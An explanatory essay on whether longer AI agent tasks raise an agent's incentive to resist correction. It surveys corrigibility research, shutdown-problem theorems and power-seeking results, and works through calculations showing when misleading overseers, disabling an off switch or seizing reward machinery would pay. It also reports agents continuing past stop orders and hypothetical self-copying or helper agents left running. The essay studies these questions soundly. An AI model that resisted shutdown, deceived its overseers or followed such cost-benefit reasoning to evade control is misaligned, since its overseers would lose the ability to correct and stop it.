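# Longer AI Agent Tasks and the Incentive to Resist Correction

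## What task length, planning horizon and correction mean

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. It reads a file, edits it, runs a test and uses the result to decide what to do next, until it finishes the work or someone ends the run. Suppose a company has an agent move its software from an old database to a new one, a job that might take a human engineer several weeks. Three days in, with two thirds of the tables copied and both databases partly in use, an engineer tells the agent to stop. The agent could stop immediately, finish the current table first, reply that stopping now would leave the company worse off, or carry on and mention the message in its final summary.

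Researchers have worried for more than a decade about whether capable agents will accept such an instruction. One reassurance is that an agent with a ten-minute job has little reason to resist, because it loses very little when someone ends the job. But agents now work for far longer than ten minutes, and some have no fixed end to their work. Whether the reassurance still holds depends a good deal on what counts as "long" and what counts as resisting.

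### Correction and resistance

Correction means a human stopping, redirecting or retraining an agent, or changing its instructions. Stopping is the bluntest form and the easiest to test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a stop request partway through recordings of coding agents at work and recorded how a model responded. The six requests resemble ordinary office messages. They include a plain "Stop now, please", a notice that the team which asked for the work has cancelled it, and a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text to process).

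Resistance means ignoring, delaying, refusing or preventing a correction, whatever the motive. Biyani and colleagues score an agent as non-compliant if it postpones the stop, rejects it or just issues its next command. They keep the agent's stated reasons apart from that score, since a stated reason does not establish a motive. One model, Kimi K3, responded to the budget warning by hurrying to apply its fix before the budget ran out. This counts as resistance, though nothing in it suggests an aversion to being switched off. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a plainer case. Agents built on two OpenAI models received an order to halt during a routine system check, and none of the 40 stopped. They ran the remaining commands, wrote their summaries and only then noted the order, sometimes with an apology. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same set-up.

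A correction also has to come from someone entitled to give it. Biyani and colleagues tested each model with 32 stop orders hidden in files and query results that the agents read as part of their tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. Stopping is the wrong response here, because anyone who can get text in front of an agent that obeys these orders can halt it. So a low rate of resistance does not by itself show that an agent is under its operator's control.

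Stopping a system also takes more than a button, although the EU's AI Act asks that high-risk systems have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) treats stopping as an institutional practice that has to settle who may stop a system and on what evidence. Perez also points out that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. For example, the migration agent may have started helper agents or scheduled a copying job for the night.

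A session is one continuous run of a deployed agent. Persistent memory is whatever the agent carries from one session to the next, including notes, files and other state. If an engineer ends a session on Wednesday, an agent with persistent memory can read its notes on Thursday and resume the plan, while an agent without it starts with no trace of Wednesday's work. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), which proposes giving agents an internal drive that lasts across tasks, treats persistence between runs as the important distinction, rather than the length of any single run. A system that keeps its state and drive between runs poses an alignment problem that inspecting one run cannot settle.

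### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction and not to work against it. The standard source for the idea is Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the four authors worked, presented it as a new problem area. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum requirements:

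- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents that it creates.

This requires much more than obeying a stop order. A migration agent that stops on command still fails the requirement on deception if its earlier progress report left out the fact that would have prompted the command. It fails the last requirement if it stops but leaves its helpers running.

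Later definitions are narrower. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) defines a corrigible agent as one that does not resist when authorised parties try to alter its initial goals and constraints. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) requires the agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The alignment wiki Arbital distinguishes an agent that does not interfere from one that actively helps, for instance by rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button. It leaves active help out of its main specification because people might prefer an AI to be passive about its own shutdown. The dispute over long tasks is mostly about non-interference.

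Getting an agent to accept correction is hard because most goals about how things turn out are more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps running. If the engineer stops the migration agent, the migration stays unfinished, which is a worse outcome by the agent's goal. The agent can therefore have a reason to resist being stopped without fearing death or having survival as a goal. Soares and colleagues extend the point to retraining, arguing that an agent that learns its programmers meant to give it a different goal still has a reason to prevent the change, because the change would make its current goal less likely to be achieved. The argument assumes an agent that picks whatever action has the highest expected value by its goal, and it is unclear how closely language models fit that description. Current models mostly do stop. In Biyani and colleagues' main tests, where the agent could verify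 who had sent the request, the non-compliance rate across seven models was between 0.8% and 3.6%, depending on the kind of task.

What an agent would lose, by the measure of its own goal, if someone stopped it now is its stake. Soares and colleagues' model of the shutdown problem shows what the stake does. The agent acts once, the programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses, the agent scores by its ordinary goal. If they press, it scores by a separate rule that rewards shutting down. Write v for what the agent expects from its ordinary goal if it behaves normally and nobody presses, c for the reward for shutting down after a press, and p for the chance of a press. Now add an underhand first action, such as misleading the programmers, which lowers v by a cost k and lowers the chance of a press by d. The underhand action has the higher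 expected score whenever

d × (v − k − c) > (1 − p) × k

The left side is the extra chance of staying in operation, times how much better operation is than shutdown after subtracting the reward lost to the underhand action. The right side is that lost reward times the chance that nobody would have pressed anyway. Suppose finishing the migration is worth 100, shutting down is worth 0, and the chance of a press is one half. A misleading report lowers the value of finishing by 10 and cuts the chance of a press to one tenth. The left side is then 0.4 × 90, or 36, and the right side is 0.5 × 10, or 5, so the misleading report has the higher expected reward. If the reward for shutting down is 80 instead, the left side falls to 4, which is less than the right side.

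The stake in this model is v − c. Raising c shrinks it, but Soares and colleagues prove that raising c too far creates the opposite incentive. If c is 120, say, the agent does better when the programmers press the button, so it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. In the simple version of the model, the programmers can remove the incentives to prevent and to cause a press by setting c equal to the best score available without one. Soares and colleagues found no general scheme that met all their requirements for shutdown.

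An agent will comply once someone presses its shutdown button if the reward for shutting down then exceeds the reward for carrying on. The difficulty is keeping the agent from acting beforehand to prevent the press. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as that of designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, that try neither to cause nor to prevent the pressing, and that otherwise pursue goals competently. Without the competence requirement, the problem would be trivial, since an agent that does nothing is easy to stop.

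### Four meanings of "horizon"

People use "horizon" loosely for at least four quantities, and not all of them affect how much an agent has at stake. Longer work does seem to mean a larger stake. The migration agent, for example, has more to lose on day three than a chatbot has in the middle of a sentence.

The most widely quoted measure of task length is the task-completion time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the horizon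 for the strongest models was about a working week in November 2026. A long task must be one that can't be split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one, but debugging a system in which each repair exposes the next fault can't be shared out that way.

METR states that this figure is not running time, which is how long an agent can work by the clock without human input. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a week of human work in an hour or an afternoon. An agent can also run for a long time and accomplish little. *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) describes setting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a variant of the Python programming language over a weekend. The model could manage its own workflow, keep records in a notes folder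 and start subagents. It ran for 35 hours, used around 4 billion tokens and, in Ronacher's judgement, delivered nothing of value.

A third quantity is the planning horizon, which is how far in the future a consequence can be and still affect an agent's choices. An agent that checks every morning for a month whether a website's security certificate has expired has a running time of a month but never needs to look past the next day. An agent that drafts a thirty-year lease in ten minutes has to consider what happens if the tenant goes bankrupt in year twenty.

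Goal scope is how much of the world and the future an agent's goal concerns, and it is separate from planning horizon. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but its goal covers one board and ends with the game. Conversely, an agent told to keep a company's costs down indefinitely has a goal with no end date, but if it takes the cheapest offer available each morning, it plans only a few hours ahead.

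Two versions of the migration agent could both have been running for three days and have the same METR score, but have different goals. One aims to complete this migration to the agreed standard. The other aims to keep the company's data in good order from now on, and the migration is this week's part of that job. If the engineer says stop, the first stands to lose the last third of the tables. The second also stands to lose everything it would have done afterwards, if its choices take those later years into account. The stake therefore depends on goal scope, planning horizon and how heavily the agent weighs later rewards against earlier ones, which is what the formal results on patience address. Running time and the task-completion time horizon, the two quantities outsiders can measure most easily, do not determine it.

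Task lengths may still be evidence about an agent's planning horizon. Whether a model that can complete week-long tasks also tends to acquire longer plans and wider goals is an empirical question that the METR figure cannot settle. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, warned in a note for METR (2026) that it is unclear what a three-year horizon would even mean. It might mean doing a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with none. Kwa wrote that METR's task suite could not be used to distinguish the two because none of its tasks involved back-and-forth with a human. For the same reason, the score does not measure how an agent responds when somebody interrupts it.

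If the case for expecting correctable agents rested on short tasks, then, does it hold when tasks last days or have no end?

One view is that an agent's stake in avoiding correction grows with the work it has left, so the reassurance that short tasks offer weakens gradually as tasks lengthen and disappears for a patient agent whose work never ends. A more pessimistic view is that the skill itself is the danger, because whatever makes an agent good at overcoming obstacles in a long task will also lead it to treat correction as an obstacle. The optimistic view is that long tasks don't require long-lasting goals, because many bounded steps, each with a goal that expires when the step is done, can add up to months of work without any agent having much to lose from being stopped.

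## The argument that short tasks give little reason to resist

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up why most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being stopped: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a formal study of off switches that Russell co-wrote, quotes the line at the start. The line gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. Fetching a coffee takes a few minutes. If a robot first spends an hour disabling its off switch in case someone presses it during the trip, it delivers the coffee an hour late.

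Resisting correction has drawbacks for an agent, such as lost time, used computing budget or the risk of discovery. The expected benefit is the work it would otherwise lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. On a short task the agent has little work to lose and there is little time in which anyone might stop it, so the expected benefit is tiny and almost any drawback outweighs it. The argument is attractive because it does not depend on good intentions. Even an agent with no regard for its operators would leave its off switch alone, provided it could compare the benefit with the drawbacks.

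*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that an agent's goal favours continuing only if continuing, with its disadvantages included, is worth more than stopping. It may not be worth more if the task is already complete or another system can take over. Even when continuing is better for its goal, the agent will not resist unless it can take some action that affects the interruption.

### A worked example

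The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose each hour of work is worth 1, there is a 1% chance each hour that someone stops the agent for good, and preventing this costs 20, the value of twenty hours' work. The agent gets to do its first hour of work with probability 0.99, its second with probability 0.99², and so on. Over a job of T hours, the expected loss from leaving the switch alone is therefore

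L(T) = T − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^T)

For a ten-hour job, this comes to 0.53 hours of work. It rises to 7.2 hours for a 40-hour job and almost exactly 20 for a 70-hour job. At 71 hours it exceeds what the agent would lose through prevention, so for shorter jobs the agent does better to accept the risk.

The expected loss grows faster than the length of the job because a longer job puts more work at risk and gives people more time to stop it. For small risks, L(T) is roughly p × T² / 2, where p is the hourly chance of a stop, so doubling the length of a job quadruples the loss. By the same formula, a ten-minute job has an expected loss of about half a second of work. However long the job, an unprotected agent can expect to complete at most 99 hours of work in total, so beyond a few hundred hours each extra hour adds almost a full hour to the loss.

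The 71-hour threshold depends entirely on the made-up inputs. If an operator quadruples the cost of prevention from 20 to 80, the safe task length only slightly more than doubles, to 159 hours. If operators become readier to intervene, and the hourly chance of a stop rises from 1% to 5%, the threshold falls from 71 hours to 37. On this reasoning, an agent has more incentive to resist operators who are more willing to correct it.

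### When the work pays off

So far, each hour of work has earned its own reward. That fits an agent answering support tickets, since each closed ticket has value whatever happens next. It fits the database migration less well, because a partly copied database may be worthless until the last table is copied. Suppose instead that a 70-hour job earns a reward of 70 on completion and nothing before. The table shows the agent's expected loss from being stopped at various points, allowing for the 1% chance of a stop in each remaining hour.

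| Hours of work left | Stake if every hour pays | Stake if only completion pays |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50.0 | 34.6 |
| 40 | 32.8 | 46.8 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 63.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 69.3 |

If the agent earns reward for every hour of work, it has less to lose as the job goes on, and it loses almost nothing if it is told to stop in the last hour. If it earns reward only for finishing, the amount it stands to lose doubles during the job and is highest just before the end. An experimenter can tell the two patterns apart by giving the same stop order early and late in the same job, which is possible with Biyani and colleagues' method of inserting stop requests into recordings of agents at work.

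That contrast applies only to an order that has already arrived. An agent that means to tamper with its off switch as a precaution against a future order should do it early under either reward pattern. With ten hours left, removing the remaining risk of shutdown is worth only 0.5 if every hour is rewarded and 6.7 if only completion is, compared with 20 and 35 at the start. But rewarding only completion lowers the threshold at which precautions become worthwhile from 71 hours to 51.

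Real jobs often don't fit neatly into either column. Stopping a migration halfway could leave the company with two inconsistent databases, which is worse than not having started, so the stake might be highest in the middle. Good notes and clean stopping points lower the stake. If another agent can pick up the job tomorrow, stopping today loses only a day, whether the job is long or short.

### Patience and the formal results

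The worked example assumes that an hour's work next week is worth the same as an hour's work now. Formal models usually give the agent a discount factor instead, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the next step's reward relative to this step's. An agent with a low discount factor behaves somewhat like an agent with a short task, because it gives later rewards little weight.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out how patient an agent must be before resistance pays. The agent earns a reward r at every step, forever, unless humans shut it down, which happens with probability p per step. At any point it can "confront" its overseers, for instance by disabling the off switch. This costs C, always succeeds, and removes the risk for good. With a discount factor γ, the agent's expected total reward is r / (1 −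 γ(1 − p)) if it never confronts, and −C + γr / (1 − γ) if it confronts immediately. Setting the two equal with C at zero gives the critical patience level:

γ* = (1 − √p) / (1 − p)

If confronting carries no added penalty, an agent does better by confronting when its discount factor is above γ*, which is about 0.91 at a 1% risk per step. The threshold exists because the agent earns nothing during the step it spends confronting. Any added penalty raises the threshold. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 facing a 1% risk does better by confronting as long as the added penalty is less than 48.75 steps of reward. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 facing a 10% risk, the limit is 3.74 steps.

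A discount factor has no meaning without a specified step length. At 0.91 per hour, an hour's work this time tomorrow counts about a tenth as much as an hour's work now. At 0.91 per year, the agent would still have reason to plan a decade ahead.

Saklakov's model has a job that never ends, whereas the reassurance about short tasks depends on the job ending. The model also assumes that the risk of shutdown never changes and that confrontation never fails. It represents an "aligned" agent as one that would suffer a practically infinite loss by confronting, so the result that aligned agents never confront more or less follows from the definition. The useful part is the trade-off among patience, the risk of shutdown and the loss from resisting, which agrees with the worked example. If resisting loses the agent one hour's work and the hourly risk is 1%, a patient agent with a finite job starts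 to gain from resisting at 14 hours. Saklakov's impatient agent with an endless job starts to gain when its discounted future adds up to about 11 steps of reward.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches a related conclusion without assuming a fixed reward at each step. The paper presents three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. The first covers agents that give up nothing by trying to influence the button. Given some conditions on its preferences, such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed.

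The second theorem concerns how often an agent will have such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and prefers finding more to finding fewer. Suppose it could find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. In the rest, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to influence how long it operates.

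The third theorem, the one relevant to short tasks, concerns what an agent will give up to prevent shutdown. Thornley calls an agent minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would accept less now in return for more later. Suppose an agent prefers carrying on to being shut down at some later step, and would give up some amount now for a larger gain at that step. Then it must prefer to give up that amount and carry on with the larger gain, rather than keep the amount and be shut down. More patient agents accept larger sacrifices for the same later gain. In the fact-finding example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first will give up all 50 to prevent a shutdown at the second step.

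The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete (for any two outcomes, it prefers one or is indifferent between them), transitive, and independent of which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when it is shut down. The conclusion might not hold for an agent that violated one of these conditions, and Thornley treats each condition as a place to look for a solution.

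The example takes only two steps, so brevity alone does not make a task safe. The result depends on the large payoff at the second step. An agent that finds 50 facts at every step gains nothing by giving up 50 now to find 50 more at the next step. The theorem therefore does not undermine the short-task argument for steady work, at least over two steps. But it suggests that when the reward comes on completion, even a brief job can justify a considerable sacrifice near the end. The theorem shows that such cases exist for any minimally patient agent. Thornley argues that useful agents will meet many of them, but how many is an empirical question.

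Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study the extreme case of a perfectly patient agent, which maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. This corresponds to a discount factor of 1. They use Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions, the best policy avoids shutdown.

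"Most" here means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states, at least as many of the possible shuffles favour avoiding shutdown as favour entering it, and usually more do. Suppose an agent could settle permanently in any of five states, each with a different reward, and one of the five is shutdown. Shutdown has the highest reward in only a fifth of the shuffles, so in the other four fifths the agent does best to stay on. The result holds because shutdown is one option and staying on leaves many, and it does not require the agent to value survival. Saklakov cites this theorem for the stronger claim that almost all reward functions lead an agent to avoid shutdown, but in general the theorem guarantees only a majority.

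An agent that maximises its long-run average reward ignores any one-off loss, however large, because the loss disappears when averaged over an endless future. The short-task argument therefore has no force for such an agent. At the other extreme, in the small environment that Turner and colleagues use as an example, an agent with a discount factor of 0 shows no tendency to seek power if the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. They proved the shutdown result only for a discount factor of exactly 1 and conjecture that agents with discount factors close to 1 also tend to seek power. The proof covers optimal policies in finite environments, and they acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex settings. They also point out that designers choose rewards carefully rather than at random, though they doubt that careful choice is enough to remove the incentive.

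Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to real training. They suppose that an agent learns a goal drawn at random from those consistent with its behaviour in training, and then meets a situation unlike any it has seen. As the discount factor rises, so that the agent gives more weight to later rewards, a larger share of the possible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this treats training as having no influence on behaviour outside the training situations. In Thorstad's example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because albino snakes are new to it. The objection looks sound against the claim that all the goals are equally likely, but it does not affect the narrower point that more of those goals give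 the agent a reason to avoid shutdown when the discount factor is higher.

If patience is the problem, developers could train agents to be impatient, for instance by rewarding them less for results that arrive later. Thornley thinks this is promising but notes that an agent that ignores next week is of limited use for work that takes a week. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, note that a goal that discounts the future heavily can favour shutting down, and ask whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will still do so in a slightly different one. They prove that, for near-optimal agents, if the expected time to shutdown is below N steps in the first setting, it is below N + 1 steps in any sufficiently similar one. The exception is an agent that can "play dead" by moving into a state that closely resembles shutdown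 but from which it can return.

### What the argument takes for granted

All of this assumes an agent that compares costs and benefits by a single measure. Thorstad (2026) doubts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this describes AI agents any better than it describes people. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other things matter too, such as fairness and the welfare of others. An agent with several goals might likewise accept correction even when it has a lot to gain by resisting.

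Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem does not account for the effects of a request. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it than drop it, but once told to drop it, the dog would rather obey. Similarly, a request to stop can change what an agent prefers, and it can also be evidence that continuing would do harm. This is a fair objection to reading the theorems as predictions about language models, which have learned a great deal about following instructions. But it requires the agent to care about the request to some degree, and the short-task argument was supposed to work without that assumption.

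An agent that doesn't weigh what it stands to lose can also resist shutdown when little is at stake. Thorstad reviews a test in which several models continued past a shutdown warning during maths exercises, where they had hardly anything to lose. Someone calculating the stakes would not have predicted this.

The argument also holds only if the agent's goal ends when the task does. T in the worked example is the length of the agent's goal, which the length of the current job only approximates. For the version of the migration agent whose aim has no end date, basing the calculation on a ten-minute repair makes the stake look too small. The same applies to an agent whose memory joins many short sessions into one long project. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on deceptive AI, the philosopher Carlsmith thinks that systems with short horizons can be quite a bit safer than those with long-term goals,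 but he considers it a fair concern that developers may lack the control over training needed to keep a system's goals short-term.

Staying on might also become a goal in its own right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how this could happen even if people want the agent to shut itself down. If training leads the agent to treat useful steps as rewarding in themselves, it gets reward for each step towards shutdown but none for having shut down, so it may do best to keep taking such steps and never finish. This mechanism is hypothetical, but if it occurred, an operator could infer very little from the length of the task about the agent's stake in staying on.

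### When resistance is cheap

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about how much work resistance takes. The worked example assumed 20 hours, which might be reasonable for an agent that has to copy itself to another server without anyone noticing. Many forms of resistance take far less. If resistance takes one hour of work, it becomes worthwhile once the task is 14 hours long. If it takes six minutes, it becomes worthwhile at five hours. If it takes 36 seconds, about the time needed to edit one line of a script, it is worthwhile on a two-hour task.

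An agent can sometimes ignore an order with no extra effort. Suppose someone tells it to stop two minutes into a ten-minute job. It is now certain to lose eight minutes of work if it complies, and it can disobey just by continuing. Eight minutes is a small loss, but it is still more than nothing. A short task therefore gives an agent good reason not to make elaborate preparations against shutdown, but any reason to obey once the order arrives has to come from something else.

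*The Off-Switch Game* shows the same thing in a model with a single action. A robot can act directly, bypassing its off switch, or announce its plan and wait, which lets a human switch it off. The model has no penalty for bypassing the switch, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effect of adding one to future work. Suppose the robot is certain that its action is worth 10, and the human mistakenly switches it off one time in a hundred. Waiting is then worth 9.9 and bypassing is worth 10, so the robot bypasses the switch even though it gains only 0.1.

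Their remedy reduces what the robot would gain by resisting shutdown, rather than making resistance harder. Suppose the robot is unsure whether its action helps the human, with a 70% chance that it is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting directly is worth 4 on average. If the human can tell which case holds and switches the robot off only when the action is harmful, waiting is worth 7 on average, so the robot does better to let the human decide. In principle this works for long tasks as well as short ones, but the incentive to wait weakens as the robot becomes more confident about what people want or less confident in their judgement.

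Operators can also restore a deterrent, for example by making resistance likely to fail and permanently stopping any agent they catch trying. Saklakov's model doesn't include this risk. In the worked example, an agent on a ten-hour job expects to complete 9.5 hours of work if it leaves the switch alone. With the risk added, an attempt to disable the switch has to succeed about 95% of the time to match that, even if the attempt has no other downside. The required success rate falls to 71% on a 70-hour job and about 20% on a 500-hour job. Good monitoring therefore protects short tasks very well but long ones less.

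The other way is to train agents to dislike interfering with their own shutdown, so that interference counts against the agent's own goal. Thornley gives two reasons for not relying on this. Developers may train an agent not to block the shutdown button, but the agent may find another method, such as a misleading argument, a decoy button or a copy of itself that does not respond to the button. The aversion may also be strong enough to hold throughout training but too weak to hold when the agent finds an opportunity to achieve far more than it ever could in training. Long tasks make this second problem worse, since an aversion strong enough to outweigh ten hours of lost work may not outweigh a thousand.

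## The argument that skill at long tasks brings resistance

The calculations so far assume that a longer job changes what an agent has to lose but not the agent itself. A more pessimistic view is that long jobs also affect what kind of agent people end up using. An agent has to overcome many obstacles to finish a month's work, and a person who tries to stop it is also an obstacle to finishing.

### Why long tasks favour agents that recover

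Suppose each step of a job has a 5% chance of a surprise, such as a failed server or a file in the wrong format. With these made-up numbers, an agent that fails whenever it meets a surprise finishes a ten-step job 60% of the time and a 200-step job about once in 28,500 attempts. An agent that recovers from 95% of surprises finishes the short job 98% of the time and the long one 61% of the time. A company that keeps the agents that do well on short jobs may therefore keep some that recover badly. If it keeps the ones that finish long jobs, nearly all of them will recover well, even if nobody was looking for that trait.

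In 2023 some people said that language models had turned out not to want much, and that anyone who had predicted goal-driven AI should change their mind. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, replied that the models' lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. If so, people would lose that reassurance as developers made models better at long tasks.

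He says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. An observer could check this from outside, and the definition doesn't cover feelings or inner workings. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but it would be natural to ascribe that goal to a blender that emptied out its oranges, went to find apples and then found a power socket. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and a chess program that wins however its opponent plays already has some of it.

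Soares had argued in an earlier comment, which a reader quoted in the Alignment Forum discussion of the post, that an agent can't avoid all this by writing a complete plan at the start and then following it. His example is a biologist running experiments. A complete plan would have to say what to do after every possible result, so 20 experiments with three possible results each would need about 3.5 billion branches. The planner would also have to work out in advance what each surprising result would mean. Keeping a reasoner running to think about the results that actually occur takes far less work. He thinks an AI that only gives advice has the same problem, because its advice will either include running such a reasoner or consist of single moves that people carry out without understanding them.

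Constant re-planning works only if the goal stays fixed, because an agent that changed its goal after every surprise would rarely achieve what it set out to do. Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological. This is true under his definition of wanting, because finishing a task full of surprises means reaching an outcome despite obstacles. How much re-planning a particular task needs is an empirical question that can't be settled from its running time alone.

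### From recovering to resisting

To conclude that an agent would have a reason to resist correction, Soares needs a second claim, for which he admits he offers even less argument. He claims that the target an AI pursues need not be the one people trained it on. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans want good food, warmth and the admiration of friends. Pursuing these led to descendants fairly reliably until people invented birth control. Soares thinks an AI will very probably end up with a similar mix of aims that merely correlated with its training target.

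Suppose people discover this only once the AI is working on harder problems than any it faced in training, and they try to shut it down. By then they have built an AI that excels at noticing when its plans have gone wrong and finding another way forward. The shutdown attempt is "just another obstacle, and you're just another wrench", where a wrench is anything that disrupts a plan.

This last step depends on the second claim, because a stop order is an obstacle only if the AI's aims differ from what its operators want, including their wish that it stop. Whether training produces that difference is an empirical question, and the comparison with evolution is weak evidence that it does. Developers can train the AI on cases where finishing the task conflicts with doing what people want, whereas evolution could not prepare anyone for contraception.

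Steven Byrnes reviewed the post in December 2024. He thought its useful point was that investors complain about the same thing that safety researchers find reassuring, which is that AI won't pursue long goals by itself. But he thought nothing in the post showed that disaster follows, partly for the reason Thorstad gives about agents with several goals: an AI's wish to act with integrity could outweigh its wish to finish the project.

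### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the way people train agents. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent's behaviour receives a numerical reward and training makes high-reward behaviour more common.

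Cohen and colleagues argue that if an advanced system aims to maximise its reward, and people at some point withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it gets the chance. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward on each day that its supervisor approves its work. The supervisor approves on 95% of days and plans to retire the agent after a year, so the agent can expect about 347 units. If it seized the machinery that delivers the reward and held it for ten years, it would collect 3,650. Assuming a failed attempt earns nothing, even an attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success would have an expected reward of 365 units, more than the agent would get by leaving things alone. An agent that cares only about today's reward would gain just 0.05 units from a successful seizure, so it would need a success rate above 95% to make an attempt worthwhile.

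The numbers are invented, but they show how this case differs from the short-task calculation. In that calculation, an agent rewarded by the hour had less to lose as its job neared the end. Here the agent's objective is the reward itself, and finishing the job doesn't reduce the value of controlling that reward for the next ten years.

The full argument appears in an earlier paper that Cohen wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, and he listed its assumptions in the podcast interview. The argument assumes that the agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can, and that it gathers information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It also assumes that the agent doesn't rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would be worthwhile, that experimenting with this doesn't have extreme drawbacks, and that the agent has some way to defeat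 human control. Under these assumptions, Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to take over its own reward and then concentrate on preventing interruptions. The chance of an interruption never falls to zero, so the agent always has a use for more resources, and he thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect. The reasoning is conceptual, and he makes no claim about whether developers will build agents that meet the assumptions.

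Cohen's mechanism depends on the agent trying to maximise reward. Soares's second claim, that an AI trained on reward would more probably end up with a tangle of other aims, makes that doubtful. Experiments showing that models trained this way don't pursue reward as such would count against Cohen's mechanism but not Soares's argument. Cohen and colleagues say that the incentive to deceive people and escape their control applies to long-term planning agents in general. Without the reward mechanism, that wider claim seems to rest on the familiar point that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running.

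It is also unclear how well the argument describes language models. Cohen said in a 2024 interview that they were technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because most of their ability came from imitating human text. Imitation worries him much less, since a better imitator of a person behaves more like that person. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for more of the models' skill now, which would make his argument more relevant to them.

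### Why the proposal is a ban

Cohen and colleagues think tests before release are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents. To find out whether an agent would escape control if it could, testers have to give it a real opportunity or a fake one. Given a real opportunity, the agent might succeed. A fake one works only if the agent can't tell that it is fake, and an agent that can tell has a good reason to behave well until deployment. Cohen adds that even if fake opportunities caught the most capable agents for years, the method would still fail on the first agent to recognize the test as fake.

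Cohen and colleagues propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also call for mandatory reporting. "Sufficiently capable" roughly means able to escape human control and take over infrastructure. To draw that line, Cohen suggested listing the abilities that would indicate this capacity and estimating how much computation and what kind of training would produce them. Systems below some amount of computation would be exempt, and so would pure imitators of people. He accepts that the rule would also cover harmless systems. Some long-term planning agents could in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but nobody yet knows how to build or recognise one.

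The definition concerns what an algorithm is designed to prefer, so a regulator could not enforce the ban with METR's time horizon, which doesn't measure how far ahead an agent plans. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how persistently an agent pursues its goals, how rigid its preferences are and how independently it operates, which is closer to the trait at issue. Regulators would set hard limits where the risks extend to society as a whole. The measures still need testing across different kinds of agent and task.

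### Does treating a bug as an obstacle mean treating the operator as one?

Chin (2026) states the simplest form of the pessimistic view in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. An agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for a long project, so it must be persistent, but persistence taken to an extreme becomes resistance to correction. Chin describes this failure as the agent confusing obstacles it should overcome with ones it should not.

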